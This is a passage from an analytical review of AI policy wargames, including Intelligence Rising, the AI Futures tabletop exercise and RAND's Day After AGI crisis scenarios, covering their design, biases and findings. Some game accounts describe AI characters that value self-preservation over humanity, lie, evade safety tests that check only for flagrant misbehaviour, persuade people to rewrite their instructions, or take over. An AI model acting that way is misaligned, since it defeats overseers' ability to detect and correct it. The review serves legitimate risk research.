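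The facilitators believe that teams had the best chance of success when they recognised the size of the problem early, built trust over years of simulated time, and eventually signed treaties with rigorous verification. Successful teams shared research findings, coordinated their safety work or agreed on common regulation. Avin and colleagues had similarly noticed in the first structured runs that agreements came more easily when cooperation began early, when the players were already inclined to cooperate, or when everyone saw a common threat, for example after a major accident.

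In some runs, players also paused AI development before anyone had reached AGI or comprehensive AI services, which left time to check that the systems were safe. The facilitators say that these pauses often prevented a catastrophe, though they consider them perhaps less realistic. Pausing at this stage is easier than delaying deployment, which no team did, because teams are giving up something they don't yet have and can still respond if a rival cheats. A team that delays deployment has to hold back a finished system while its rivals may be about to release theirs. In the RAND model of a repeated race, restraint also becomes harder as the arrival of AGI gets more likely.

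Almost every run had at least one team that championed AI safety. The facilitators think this was often crucial, but since nearly all runs had such a team, its presence can't explain much of the difference between good and bad runs. Verification is a better candidate because it varied more. Government teams rarely prioritized audits of AI companies, even though deception was common.

The rules make cheating harder when teams have invested in verification, so the game partly assumes that verification works. It can still show whether players think to invest in inspections in time, and most did not. The link between early trust and good endings may not be causal, because a group of cooperative people will probably both build trust early and behave well at the end.

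The dice also add noise. Suppose careful groups end with a 90 per cent chance of safety and careless groups with 70 per cent. Five careful runs would all end well 59 per cent of the time, and five careless runs 17 per cent. With only a few good endings, a facilitator could easily credit a policy for a lucky roll. Facilitators would learn more by running the game with matched groups, giving half of them a working inspection regime at the start, and comparing how often each half reaches the final turn with a treaty intact.

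### How much the designers and players put in

Some findings follow closely from the game's design. Gruetzemacher and colleagues explain that they built the game so that, unless governments act early, "companies will race ahead and generate concerns which states then need to deal with". They report that companies outpaced governments in most runs. The players could have prevented this, so the result is still somewhat informative, but the designers had made it the default. A government team also gets only two policy actions per two-year turn, or eight by the end of the fourth. Real governments can take more than one action a year, and they are slow for other reasons.

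Players also pursued cyber and military strength partly because a three-point lead wins the game. A real government may want such a lead too, but no one would declare it the winner for reaching it.

The designers made technology progress faster than their own median estimates so that players would leave thinking progress might be faster than they had expected. A short timeline also kept the political world familiar. The designers later found, to their chagrin, that the fast schedule had been surprisingly accurate. This weakens the objection that the game is unrealistically fast, at least for the years up to 2024, but it is little evidence of whether the pace is realistic at the top of the technology tree, where the most dramatic events happen.

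The game's choice of companies was less accurate. It gave the leading roles to large firms, while smaller companies produced many of the most innovative systems. The designers had chosen Microsoft mainly because of its investment in OpenAI, assuming the partnership would last.

The portrayal of China deserves particular caution. The facilitators describe the Chinese team as relatively rational and consistent in reducing extreme risks, and typically more responsible and predictable than the American team. When China won, teams had often also reduced the safety risks as far as possible. Over the years, the facilitators became more willing to accept a Chinese victory in an AI race, especially with an agreement that protected the autonomy of Western states.

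However, 21 of the runs took place in Britain and seven in the United States, eight were fully remote, and none of the locations listed is in China. The players came mostly from Europe and North America, and many were less comfortable in Chinese roles than in Western ones. The facilitators doubt that comfort indicates accuracy. Even American players had trouble switching from a president of one party to a president of the other. When China acts responsibly in these runs, that is therefore evidence of what such players believe about China.

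The rules may reinforce the effect. The Chinese team faces no elections and can nationalise its technology company more easily, so a player in that role who worries about AI risk can act on his own priorities with few constraints. An American player with the same worries has to deal with voters, Congress and at least one independent-minded company.

The players' interest in AI risk biases the findings in different directions. It probably made safety champions more common than they would be among real executives. One would also expect it to make players unusually willing to delay a dangerous system, but none did, which is more striking than it would be among players who had never thought about the subject. But people take risks in a game that they would not take in life, and many players surely wanted to see the dice roll after four hours of play.

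### Facilitators as witnesses

The facilitators designed the game, ruled on the players' actions, remembered the results and wrote them up. They acknowledge pushing the stories in particular directions, both explicitly and implicitly. They are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation, and they recruit new facilitators through their own professional networks.

The facilitators' rulings also differed. The paper gives the examples of how to resolve the nationalisation of a company and how to decide whether an advanced system is safe. These rulings affect some of the most important findings, on national blocs and how the games ended. A difference between two runs may therefore come from the players or from the facilitator.

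The three facilitators' accounts are also not independent. They regularly exchanged lessons and sometimes ran games together, so they had been discussing the same events for years by the time they wrote their separate lists. For the runs without a form, they relied on other notes or on memory, in some cases after more than three years. A run that ended in nuclear war is easier to remember than one that ended uneventfully, so words like "often" could overstate how frequently dramatic outcomes occurred.

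The record is most useful for showing what can happen and by what steps. For example, it gives good reason to think that a race can end in an attack by the losing side, and that negotiators can wait too long to agree on a treaty. It is a poor basis for estimating how often either would happen, even among similar players. The team could partly address this with little effort by publishing the rankings of the eleven themes from the 17 completed forms, along with the facilitator and type of group for each run. Readers could then at least see whether the three facilitators recorded the same patterns. Observers who had no part in the design could also record patterns in new runs. CSER says that the team surveys players before and after the game, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention a separate study that uses surveys and interviews to assess the game's influence on players.

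### Changes to the game

The 43 runs used an older version of the game. In 2023, the designers introduced a "policy tree", based on research into how governments might regulate the most advanced AI, and they excluded every run that used it from the study. The study found that government players struggle to invent effective policies, which could change if the tree gives them a set of policies to work from. Comparing runs with and without the tree would be valuable because the two versions are otherwise similar. At a participant's request, the designers also added a separate mechanism for computing power, which had become one of the most contested resources.

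The companies in the game have also changed. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* describes a version in which they may be OpenAI and DeepSeek, with Google or another firm as an optional team. A full game takes four to five hours, and Gruetzemacher told Axios that attempts to make it much shorter had not worked. He also said he would like to bring the game to officials in Washington.

Technology Strategy Roleplay, the charity that has overseen *Intelligence Rising* since 2022, has also designed a game with Google DeepMind about how AI may affect science and society. Brammer, Vora and colleagues describe the new game in *Science 2030* and report that more than 250 people, including some from governments, have played *Intelligence Rising*. In June 2026, the charity, Google DeepMind and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency presented the new game at *Decision-Making at the Edge* (2026),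 a session at SXSW London. The game's players deal with conflicts between the timelines, incentives and priorities of different institutions over the next five years of AI in science.

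## Exercises in which players write a shared future, and what players report

*Intelligence Rising* has scores, a technology tree and conditions for winning. Some other exercises mainly produce a story of how advanced AI arrived, which the players improvise together. The best known is the tabletop exercise of the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts the development of AI. According to its *About Us* page, the team has developed and run more than 30 iterations, with players including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staffers and journalists.

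### A race already under way

The exercise takes four hours, suits 8 to 14 people and begins partway through *AI 2027*, a scenario the project published. In the scenario, it is April 2027, and an American company has just built an AI that outperforms human programmers. China has stolen the AI's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and can run its own copy. AI is speeding up research on both sides.

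The team starts here because it considers this the last point in its scenario that is close to a robust prediction. It thinks governments are unlikely to intervene strongly before an AI can do a research engineer's job, and it doubts that any company will soon be secure enough to keep China out. After that, governments would consider extreme moves, and the players explore which ones.

The late start makes this exercise less useful for studying cooperation. The facilitators of *Intelligence Rising* associated good endings with trust that teams had built over years of simulated time. In this exercise, play begins after a theft and during a close race, and in one variant players had only about nine months before superintelligence. If they can't agree on a treaty, that is weak evidence about what governments could achieve with several years.

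In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, AI researcher Steven Adler describes an afternoon role-play with a dozen people. Adler played the AI. Others played the US president and his chief of staff, and one man played the entire AI safety community. Each 30-minute round covered a few months, during which the AI became more capable, including at training its successors. The players chose their characters' actions, but AI progressed at the pace forecast in *AI 2027* whatever they did.

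Adler played an AI and began by rolling dice for its values. The AI wasn't evil, but it would choose its own preservation over doing right by humanity if it couldn't have both. In *Intelligence Rising*, a dice roll determines whether a finished system is safe. In Adler's exercise, the danger comes from the person playing the AI, who can bargain, wait and lie, and who may benefit when the other players quarrel. The race models described earlier include no such party.

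The obvious weakness, as Adler admits, is that he is not a superintelligence, so his plans were probably worse than a real one's would be. A facilitator can compensate by letting the AI's plans succeed more easily, but has to guess by how much. A session may therefore understate or overstate what a very capable AI could do, and nobody present can tell which.

### From the exercises to *AI 2027* and back

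Four of the project's staff, including its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote the content of *AI 2027*, and the writer Scott Alexander made it more readable. They drew on more than a dozen tabletop exercises with hundreds of participants, separate forecasts by a firm called FutureSearch, and comments from hundreds of readers. The exercises' contribution is hard to separate from the rest. They were probably most useful for finding gaps in the scenario, because a person playing China will ask why China would do nothing for three months, a question a lone writer may overlook.

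The scenario now also influences the exercise, which takes its opening and pace from *AI 2027*. If later runs end much as the scenario does, they don't independently confirm it. The AI Futures Project reports that most runs end with the development of superintelligence, cyberattacks always occur, Taiwan is sometimes invaded, and a few runs escalate to a third world war. The cyberattacks and the superintelligence are unsurprising, given an opening in which China has just stolen an AI and research is accelerating.

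The differences between runs are more informative because the runs all began from the same opening. In some, governments paid so little attention that they ceded power to the leading company. The AI followed human intentions in some runs and not in others, though this partly depends on the values its player starts with.

The project also offers $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. Writing one may test the project's assumptions better than another run would because, unlike the players, a writer can change the opening.

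### A cautious America and a cautious China

A participant in two variants of the exercise has described how each ended. In the first, which resembled a scenario called "Plan A", the American executive was far more worried about AI, and more competent, than the participant expects the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI development for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the second, called "Optimal China", the Chinese government was the worried and competent one, and it considered both human extinction and American dominance in AI unacceptable. The other human players acted as they expected their characters to, and the AIs won easily.

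The participant attributed the difference to leverage. The United States has more computing power and more influence abroad, so it can probably win a race if talks fail. China can't, so it gains from almost any deal that gives it a share of the future. China proposed its own treaty but couldn't persuade even Brazil, an economic partner, to support it, because Brazil was afraid to oppose the United States.

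A small calculation shows why this is plausible. Suppose the United States would win a race 80 per cent of the time if there were no AI takeover. Winning is worth 1, while losing or a takeover is worth 0. A treaty would remove the risk of takeover and split the gains equally, giving each country 0.5. China can expect at most 0.2 from racing, so it signs however dangerous it thinks the race is. The United States can expect 0.8 if it sees no danger, and it signs only if it thinks the chance of a takeover is above 37.5 per cent. With these numbers, a treaty depends only on how likely the American government thinks a takeover is.

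China could still offer the United States a larger share, say 0.85, and keep 0.15. It would prefer that to racing if it put the chance of a takeover above 25 per cent. But in this variant China also refused to accept American dominance, which rules out such a lopsided bargain. The two variants therefore differ in more than which government is cautious.

The calculation makes the explanation credible, but the two runs add little support. If the choice of variant made no difference and humans won half of all runs, two runs would still end differently half the time. The player acting as the AI also draws its goals from a distribution that includes good, bad and mixed goals, so one group may have faced a more dangerous AI. Whoever decided how Brazil would react also influenced the result, as did the player for China, who Kokotajlo thinks could have been bolder.

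Even a few more runs would help. Suppose organisers assigned six groups at random, three to each variant, and humans won all three runs of one variant and lost all three of the other. Luck alone would split three wins and three losses this way, in one direction or the other, one time in ten. With four runs of each variant, the chance of such a split falls to about 3 per cent. The organisers would also need to give the AI the same goals in both variants and keep the same facilitator, or at least balance goals and facilitators across the variants.

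The participant's account is much better evidence of how a failure might happen. In the China run, the AI wanted power but observed some ethical limits. The American companies' safety tests missed the problem because they mostly checked for flagrant misbehaviour, which this AI would never have committed. The participant also concluded that an AI that obeys its written instructions can become dangerous if it uses persuasion to influence how people rewrite them. The participant wasn't sure whether real AIs will be as persuasive as the ones in these games.

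In the same run, missiles destroyed many of the world's data centres, which made Taiwan more important. Suppose the world has 100 units of computing power and Taiwan's factories add 3 a month. If an attack destroys 80 units, a month of production rises from 3 per cent of the stock to 15 per cent. The arithmetic is simple, but few people would think to do it until a player had destroyed the data centres.

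### Broiler chickens and a grounded air fleet

Other organisers have adapted the format to their own concerns. Sentient Futures, which works on the welfare of all sentient beings, first ran the AI Futures exercise unchanged to learn its mechanics. It then ran a version about animal welfare at one conference and revised it for another, in Warsaw in September 2025. Its *AGI × Animals Wargame* describes the Warsaw run, in which 19 leaders of the animal movement played four rounds in three hours. Most worked in pairs, playing governments, AI companies, meat producers, makers of alternative proteins, campaigners, funders and the media.

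The story began in January 2029, when China introduced an AI system for raising caged chickens in China and parts of Africa. In the first round, the American government banned cultivated meat. Campaigners organised a strike by vegan employees of an AI company, which worked until American companies developed AGI after the second round. The company could then replace the strikers, and the government ordered it to fire them. The United States and China agreed to pause AI development, but the agreement soon collapsed, and by the last turn China was stockpiling food for a war.

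Sentient Futures reports that all its runs ended in escalation between the United States and China, and one player found it striking that both animal welfare versions ended that way. But the runs shared a template built around an AI race between those two countries, which makes it less striking that they ended the same way. If the organisers ran the game again, they would want to force more of the players' actions to concern animals. They also caution that the game was only as good as the players' ability to model their characters, and most of these players know far more about animal campaigns than about arms control.

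The organisers also note that some events that seemed extreme in play had real counterparts. In the game, a frustrated donor tried to kill the president, and the day after the game the activist Charlie Kirk was assassinated. But a run contains dozens of events, so some will resemble the news in any eventful month.

The strike was probably the most useful episode for the campaigners. It gave them a specific reason to doubt striking as a tactic, namely that workers lose their bargaining power once an AI can do their jobs. They can examine that argument without believing the rest of the story.

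Staff at the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences (HvA) built a megagame for students and colleagues. HvA's *Age of Intelligence* describes the December 2024 run, in which thirty people played nine rounds in three hours. Five teams represented major powers and technology companies with unequal resources, and two people played alone, as an environmental activist and an investigative journalist. The teams had to decide, for example, whether to share advanced safety methods with a competitor to prevent a possible catastrophe.

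The game master, Karel Millenaar, announced that a cyberattack had grounded all air traffic. After that, teams could not send representatives across the room. This was good design, because players had to work with missing information instead of just hearing about it. Several players described the experience as chaos, which HvA regards as part of its value. One said it was easy to let your morals slide when there were material goals to achieve.

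### Freedom and hurried rulings

Chaos is less welcome when a facilitator has to rule on the players' actions. The table below shows roughly how long the facilitator has for each ruling if every party takes one action per round and rulings take up half the round.

| Exercise | Players | Parties that act | Minutes per round | Seconds per ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures, Adler's session | about 12 | about 12 | 30 | 75 |
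| Sentient Futures, Warsaw | 19 | about 10 | 45 | 135 |
| HvA, Amsterdam | 30 | 7 | 20 | 86 |

A facilitator might have about a minute and a half to decide whether a blockade succeeds, who finds out and how it affects the supply of chips. One player who had tried both an AI Futures exercise and a 90-minute game complained that, in both, an overworked game master made quick calls instead of responding faithfully to people's creative strategies. The player thought the shorter game had taught roughly as much as the AI Futures session, which had lasted more than six hours by the player's estimate.

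The designers of *Intelligence Rising* would disagree, since they tried and failed to make their game much shorter. Even its abbreviated version takes about three hours, according to Axios. Gruetzemacher also prefers to run it in person, because online players start checking their email. Both views may be right, since players can learn one vivid lesson in 90 minutes but need longer to form a treaty, keep it for a while and see it come under strain.

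*Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, by a game designer new to AI safety, criticises the creative freedom given to players in *The Endgame*, a game by D. Scott Phoenix that about 40 people tested in Berkeley. Over three rounds, teams of three played companies, governments, investors, the public and the AI. They could declare almost any action, such as releasing a model or attacking another country, subject only to the game master's judgement. The United States and China were soon at war. The public team had little to do for two rounds and then attempted a coup, which the game never resolved. Some players weren't sure whether the AI team was an independent superintelligence or a group of criminals misusing a powerful model.

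The designer would make every action use up one or more of five resources: chip fabrication, infrastructure, computing power, talent and capital. The AI's players would start out able to do very little and gain abilities as companies released better models, and the other teams wouldn't know how much they could do. Phoenix kept the rules simple so that people could learn them quickly, which the designer considers reasonable for his purpose.

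Resource limits would spare the game master many rulings and make an insight like the one about Taiwan's factories easier to reach. But it isn't obvious how many chips or how much talent a clever treaty should require, so it seems best to have fixed rules for quantities that come up every round and leave politics to the game master's judgement.

The choice of teams matters just as much. Phoenix dropped the European Union team because its players found little to do. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* objects that a game world with only two states may presuppose conflict between them, and suggests including a few powers whose alliances can shift. This would be worth testing in the AI Futures format too, where many stories become a conflict between two sides.

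Preparation can also relieve some of the pressure. *Two AI-risk-related game design ideas* proposes a role-playing game about an AI takeover, with written rules, background, characters and advice for the game master, so that friends could play it in an evening. Sentient Futures has published its scenario, role cards and slides for others to reuse. It also gave each player a set of probability cards, presumably for estimating how likely an action was to succeed.

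Estimates of that kind bring an exercise close to a matrix game, in which players argue for and against each action before rolling dice to decide whether it succeeds. The method works well for an export ban, because everyone can picture how it might fail, but poorly for a superintelligence. Players will rate plans they can't follow as unlikely to work, and those may be the superintelligence's best plans.

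### Players on their own decisions

After one online run of *Intelligence Rising*, the facilitator and three players each wrote an account. The American team had spent years of simulated time on a treaty under which the American and Chinese governments would police their companies' research. Alphabet then openly began work on a system close to AGI, and China attacked Alphabet's headquarters. An observer would probably conclude that the company had given in to temptation.

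The players gave a messier explanation. The American player had feared that China was about to win through cyber power and had agreed to ignore Alphabet's work on cyber weapons, but nothing more. Alphabet's player reasoned that if anyone was going to build transformative AI, it should be the team that had done the most safety research. This player had wanted to build it secretly but hadn't understood how secret actions worked. China's player had asked for the role because the others seemed likely to be kind and trusting, and hoped to teach them to be careful. While redrafting the treaty, this player left out a ban on hacking, and the American player signed in a hurry without noticing.

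The treaty failed because of temptation, fear, a loose private understanding and a misread rule. Only the players could have revealed this. A designer would want to explain secret actions better before concluding anything about companies that break treaties in public. The American player also admitted to switching between imitating a plausible administration and playing an altruist who had infiltrated one, and wished the game had a way for everyone to win together.

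Players' accounts are subject to faulty memory and self-justification. Alphabet's player wrote a few days later and warned that some details might be wrong. This player recalled that the teams never signed the more detailed treaty, which is hard to reconcile with the signing that China's player describes. Comparing several accounts of one run can reveal such conflicts, but the participant in the two AI Futures variants had to keep their role and the other players' names confidential, so outsiders can't easily find a second account to compare.

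Asking players for their reasons can also change how a choice looks. *Wargaming AGI Development*, a forum post in favour of such games, retells a military teacher's experience with a game about the war between Athens and Sparta. Four of his five Athenian teams attacked Syracuse, although they all knew that the real attack had ended in disaster. When he asked why, they all said that Persia threatened their grain supply and that there was plenty of grain near Syracuse. He had thought the attack was a blunder, but his students showed him a sensible motive for it.

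The post does not claim that games about AGI can predict what will happen, because nobody has a good enough model of the subject to build into the rules. It argues that games are useful because they produce concrete situations in which several factors interact, and because the players all know what happened and so can argue about it efficiently. A sceptical commenter doubted that anyone could design useful scenarios about something so speculative. That doubt is fair if the aim is to forecast, but when a player finds a flaw in a treaty, people can check it by reading the treaty, however unlikely the story around it.

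Players' accounts can't be used to estimate how often anything happens, because people write about the sessions that shook them. Collecting more accounts in the same way won't help. If one run in five ends in disaster, and players are four times as likely to write about those runs as about the others, half of all published accounts will describe a disaster. Organisers could reduce this bias by collecting written reasons for every move, as RAND's referees could in the 1950s, and by publishing those from uneventful runs too.

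## RAND's repeated crisis exercises on AGI

RAND now runs crisis exercises called Day After AGI on a platform named Infinite Potential. Its staff write a crisis in advance, present it to one group after another and take notes each time. They then combine the notes in after-action reports, which describe what players said and did. This design is nearly the opposite of that used in the AI Futures exercise and similar exercises, where players make up so much of the story that runs are hard to compare.

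### Two hours, two turns and three questions

In a typical session, 10 to 16 people play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in an emergency. The facilitator plays the national security adviser and chairs the meeting. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) explains that players need no preparation, and that each represents the interests of an assigned post without having to imitate anyone who has held it. In Schelling's terms, the players are closer to advising what the government ought to do than to guessing what it would do.

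The crisis takes place 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present. In the first turn, an expert briefs the group on what intelligence agencies and the public know. The players ask questions, debate their objectives and discuss courses of action that their imaginary staffs have prepared. In the second turn, the crisis gets worse or changes direction, and the players repeat these steps and then review their earlier decisions. Some groups also discuss what the government could have done to prevent the crisis.

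Meanwhile, notetakers listen for answers to three questions:

1. Which issues did the players need to judge, and what information did they want?
2. Which capabilities did they wish they had?
3. Which playbooks, or plans prepared in advance, did they need?

Smith and colleagues think AGI's effects are too uncertain for the US government to rely mainly on policies made in advance, so policy will more likely develop through crises. If people in an imagined crisis repeatedly try to use something the government lacks, officials could start building it now. RAND's earlier Day After exercises used the same method to study nuclear proliferation and, in *Strategic Information Warfare*, attacks on information systems.

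The format is short so that RAND can repeat it with many kinds of people. According to RAND's Rich Girven, the team had completed 52 runs of nine scenarios by October 2025, for a total of more than 1,400 player-hours. That is about 13 people per two-hour run.

But a short session leaves little time to work anything out. If the briefings and closing review take half an hour, 12 players share the remaining 90 minutes, or seven and a half minutes each across both turns. Players can name a problem in that time, but they can rarely negotiate a treaty or find the flaw in someone else's plan.

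Players also never find out whether their advice was good, because the second turn follows the script whatever they recommended in the first. The fixed script leaves the facilitator almost nothing to adjudicate, which avoids the hurried rulings that players of freer games complained about. But it also means a reckless recommendation has no consequences for the group.

### Robot Insurgency and the question of blame

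RAND ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and reports describe similar attacks around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents, programs that act on their own, which no one controls. The agents are spreading through the world's digital systems and have begun to take over factories. They don't communicate, and their motives are unknown. In July 2026, AI agents attacked a real company, Hugging Face, though on a far smaller scale.

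In all four runs, the players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed.

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | Part for China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
| Rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Necessary partner |

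The players recognised that they couldn't do all of this at once, since Beijing would hardly help contain an AI while American forces mobilised around Taiwan. They therefore looked for "no-regret" options that would make sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Beijing might see a sudden effort to protect American military communications as preparation for war, but no one was playing Beijing, so it was no player's job to point this out.

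Since the attacks in the scenario hit other countries too, a Chinese committee with the same facts might well suspect Washington. Each government could then plan a strike against the other, even if both would prefer joint containment to a war over an attack that neither had launched. The script sets up this coordination failure from missing information and fear very well, but it cannot happen in the exercise because the players represent only one government.

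In the second turn, all four groups wanted international cooperation, including with China. They thought a back channel to Beijing about rogue AI, set up before any crisis, would help by making both sides familiar with the threat. They also wanted to attack the AI agents, and suggested measures from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. One group realised that the agents had probably compromised the communications that any coordinated response would depend on.

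Two groups discussed the public's role and disagreed about it. Some players wanted civilians to help by destroying robots and other systems that might be dangerous. Others feared that vigilantes would wreck the machines needed to end the crisis.

The groups differed a lot. Of the 50 places across the four groups, current or former senior officials ("principals") filled seven, other current or former government staff filled ten, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled 33. Everyone in the fourth group had government experience, while nine of the 12 people in the third were junior analysts. Running one script with such different groups is a good way to find out whether officials were quicker than analysts to blame China, but Smith and colleagues report the four runs together.

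RAND also made small changes to the scenario and the courses of action between runs to sharpen the discussion. That is sensible for a workshop, but it makes differences between the groups harder to interpret. The prepared courses of action may matter more, since an imaginary staff's proposal to shut down digital systems could itself lead players to ask for a better way to do it. A few runs without prepared options would show what players ask for unprompted.

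### Cyber Surprise and the pressure to strike first

The attacker's identity is also uncertain in Cyber Surprise, but here the players are running out of time. American intelligence learns that China has developed LING MAO, an AI system that automates software engineering, including fixing security flaws. As the system comes into use, American spies begin to lose their long-standing access to Chinese networks. Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American banks, manufacturers and telecommunications, and disrupt Taiwan just before a typhoon that threatens its chip production. The evidence suggests that China is responsible but doesn't prove it.

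RAND ran the scenario six times in 2025, according to *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter summary of the exercises' findings. Many players favoured sabotaging the Chinese system or exploiting the remaining access before it disappeared, and some raised the idea of stealing the model. Several described the choice as "use it or lose it".

A rough calculation shows how strong this pressure can be. Suppose sabotage has a 60 per cent chance of working today. Success is worth 10 if China launched the attacks, and any strike on an innocent China is worth −10. The United States can also wait a week, learn for certain who was responsible, and strike only if it was China. If *p* is the chance that China is to blame, striking now is worth 6*p* − 10(1 − *p*). If American access stays intact, waiting is worth 6*p*, which is never less than the value of striking now.

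If China's repairs cut the chance of success to 20 per cent by the end of the week, waiting is worth only 2*p*, and striking now is better once the players are about 71 per cent sure that China is to blame. If they rate the harm of a mistaken strike at 4 instead of 10, 50 per cent is enough. The players' aims are the same in every case, and the loss of access alone gives them a reason to act on suspicion.

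Fast attribution would reduce much of this pressure. If investigators could identify the attacker within a day, when the chance of success had fallen only to 55 per cent, an immediate strike would make sense only above about 95 per cent certainty (with the harm from a mistake back at 10). This seems a better reason to invest in attribution than players' requests for it in several scenarios. It assumes that the investigators are right, but an AI able to compromise the world's communications might also be able to plant evidence.

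Besides the attacks, the players feared a lasting shift in the balance of power, which would be a reason to sabotage LING MAO even if China were innocent of the attacks. The calculation therefore probably understates the temptation to sabotage it. The American side first becomes alarmed because China has fixed its own software. A purely defensive improvement can thus give a rival a reason to attack, and if Chinese leaders foresee this, they have a reason to hide the improvement or strike first.

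The sessions suggest that informed people find the argument for striking persuasive under this kind of deadline. They do not show that American officials would usually escalate in such a crisis, because the script removes access to Chinese networks and adds a wave of attacks within days, and players do not have to live with retaliation.

### Disagreement within one government

Before two countries can agree on a treaty, each has to decide what it wants. In Two Moonshots, people at the same table often wanted different things, even though they had the same briefing.

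*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) covers six runs of the exercise. The players first learn from intelligence reports that China's Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company claims it has already crossed a threshold that amounts to AGI and asks the government for direct support.

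Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to hinder Chinese progress or speed up America's. Those who put more weight on safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage for an entente with China. They disagreed about whether winning a race is worth more than holding back together, which resembles the difference between the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. In RAND's formal race models, cooperation depends on a shared understanding of the danger, which these players lacked even though they were advising the same president. A Chinese negotiator might reasonably wonder which group would have more influence over the president a year later.

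Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage recommended more aggressive measures, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. If the second country could soon obtain most of the same benefits, countries would have little reason to take great risks to be first. Predd and colleagues report that players wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether the advantage would last. Agencies probably could not do so with much confidence in the week after a breakthrough.

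In the Viral Uplift scenario, the accidental release of a virus designed with AI causes a pandemic, and several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants. Here too, players disagreed about whether AI merely amplifies existing threats or changes them fundamentally, and about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people likely to misuse them. They gave the highest priority to biological surveillance and early warning, which makes sense because early warning helps however those questions are answered.

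### Companies, agencies, states and allies

The reports repeatedly describe organisations that would have to work together but are not ready to, for different reasons that would require different remedies.

Governments depend on AI companies for information that the companies have reasons to withhold or exaggerate. In Two Moonshots, the government has to judge a claim to have built AGI from a firm that is asking it for help. Players were often willing to provide capital, looser energy regulation and even access to classified data. In Robot Insurgency, players needed companies to shut down machines the companies had built or sold. Many of those machines might come from abroad, so an arrangement with American firms alone would not be enough. Players also noted that most people with the skills to analyse a rogue AI work in the private sector.

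Exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France sharpened the conflict of interest. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes how 15 to 20 senior officials in each country played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks. The state had publicly backed and funded the model's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a failure and damaging a strategic asset. The officials could not reliably test the model and had to depend on the developer's account of the risks.

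The second turn introduced an equally capable competing model that had few safeguards and was open-weight, so anyone could download and run it. In the first turn, ministers could at least threaten to withdraw the developer's funding, but that threat does not work once thousands of people have copied the model. The two turns are well designed because officials face nearly the same danger with and without a company they can pressure. The contrast suggests that governments should attach information-sharing conditions to public funding before a crisis. Shamir and colleagues also see funding and procurement as leverage.

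In another RAND study, *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) examined what business and civil society could do where governments are too slow. They combined observations from five tabletop exercises with interviews and a literature review. This is a sound way to use exercises, because people who work in these organisations can correct what players assume about them.

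RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven games held between June 2025 and April 2026. Players included former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers. In the Societal Warfare scenario, China runs an information campaign that exploits American anger about AI safety and lost jobs, then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled to tell protest from foreign influence and to decide on a response in time. RAND concluded that state and local officials may face such a campaign first, without clear contact with federal agencies or much understanding of the systems under attack.

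However, all the players in Societal Warfare took federal roles, so no one played a governor who might want control over the National Guard or belong to a party that benefits from the unrest. Better communication would not solve those problems of incentives and mistrust. RAND also found that hostile messages succeed because people already distrust the government and AI firms. This may be true, but it is the judgment of players who did not represent the public.

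RAND also recommends sharing information faster across agencies and clarifying who has authority to act. The exercise format probably understates this problem. Players all hear the same briefing, so no agency can withhold information, and nobody's budget or career depends on which department takes charge. Giving each department a separate briefing with a few facts missing would let the problem arise in play.

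In the European exercises, officials debated whether to trust only small groups of close partners with intelligence about threats or to share it more widely, possibly even with adversaries. Wide sharing helps more potential victims but may show attackers what investigators know. International negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis, so Shamir and colleagues call for arrangements that governments can activate quickly. RAND draws a similar lesson from Societal Warfare, where players saw a need for allies to identify attackers and respond jointly but found few mechanisms for doing so.

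Some of the same problems arose in scenarios without an attack. In RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios*, which covers 26 games, players warned that AGI could displace workers faster than retraining or unemployment programmes could respond. They saw that adopting AI quickly to keep up with China could worsen instability at home, while slowing down could mean losing ground economically and geopolitically. They found no easy way to avoid both risks.

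RAND's recommendations include international coordination on taxing AI, to stop capital from moving to wherever taxes are lowest. Suppose two countries each host AI firms with profits of 100 and tax them at 20 per cent, so each collects 20. If one cuts its rate to 12 per cent and attracts all the firms, it collects 24 and the other nothing. If both cut, the firms stay where they are and each country collects 12. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each country collects more by cutting its rate, whether or not the other does, yet both end up with less than if neither had cut. The lost revenue could cause a plan for retraining workers to run out of money.

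### How many games, and how much agreement

RAND's reports overlap, so their game counts can't be added together. Besides the economic report, RAND has published a synthesis of 26 games about a period in which technical control, economic stability and social legitimacy might collapse. The synthesis covers five scenarios, which are Cyber Surprise, Remote Control, Business and Civil Society, and two about energy, set in Europe and on the Korean Peninsula. The economic report also includes Business and Civil Society, along with a scenario called Economic Crisis.

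| Scenario or synthesis | Games | Period |
|---|---|---|
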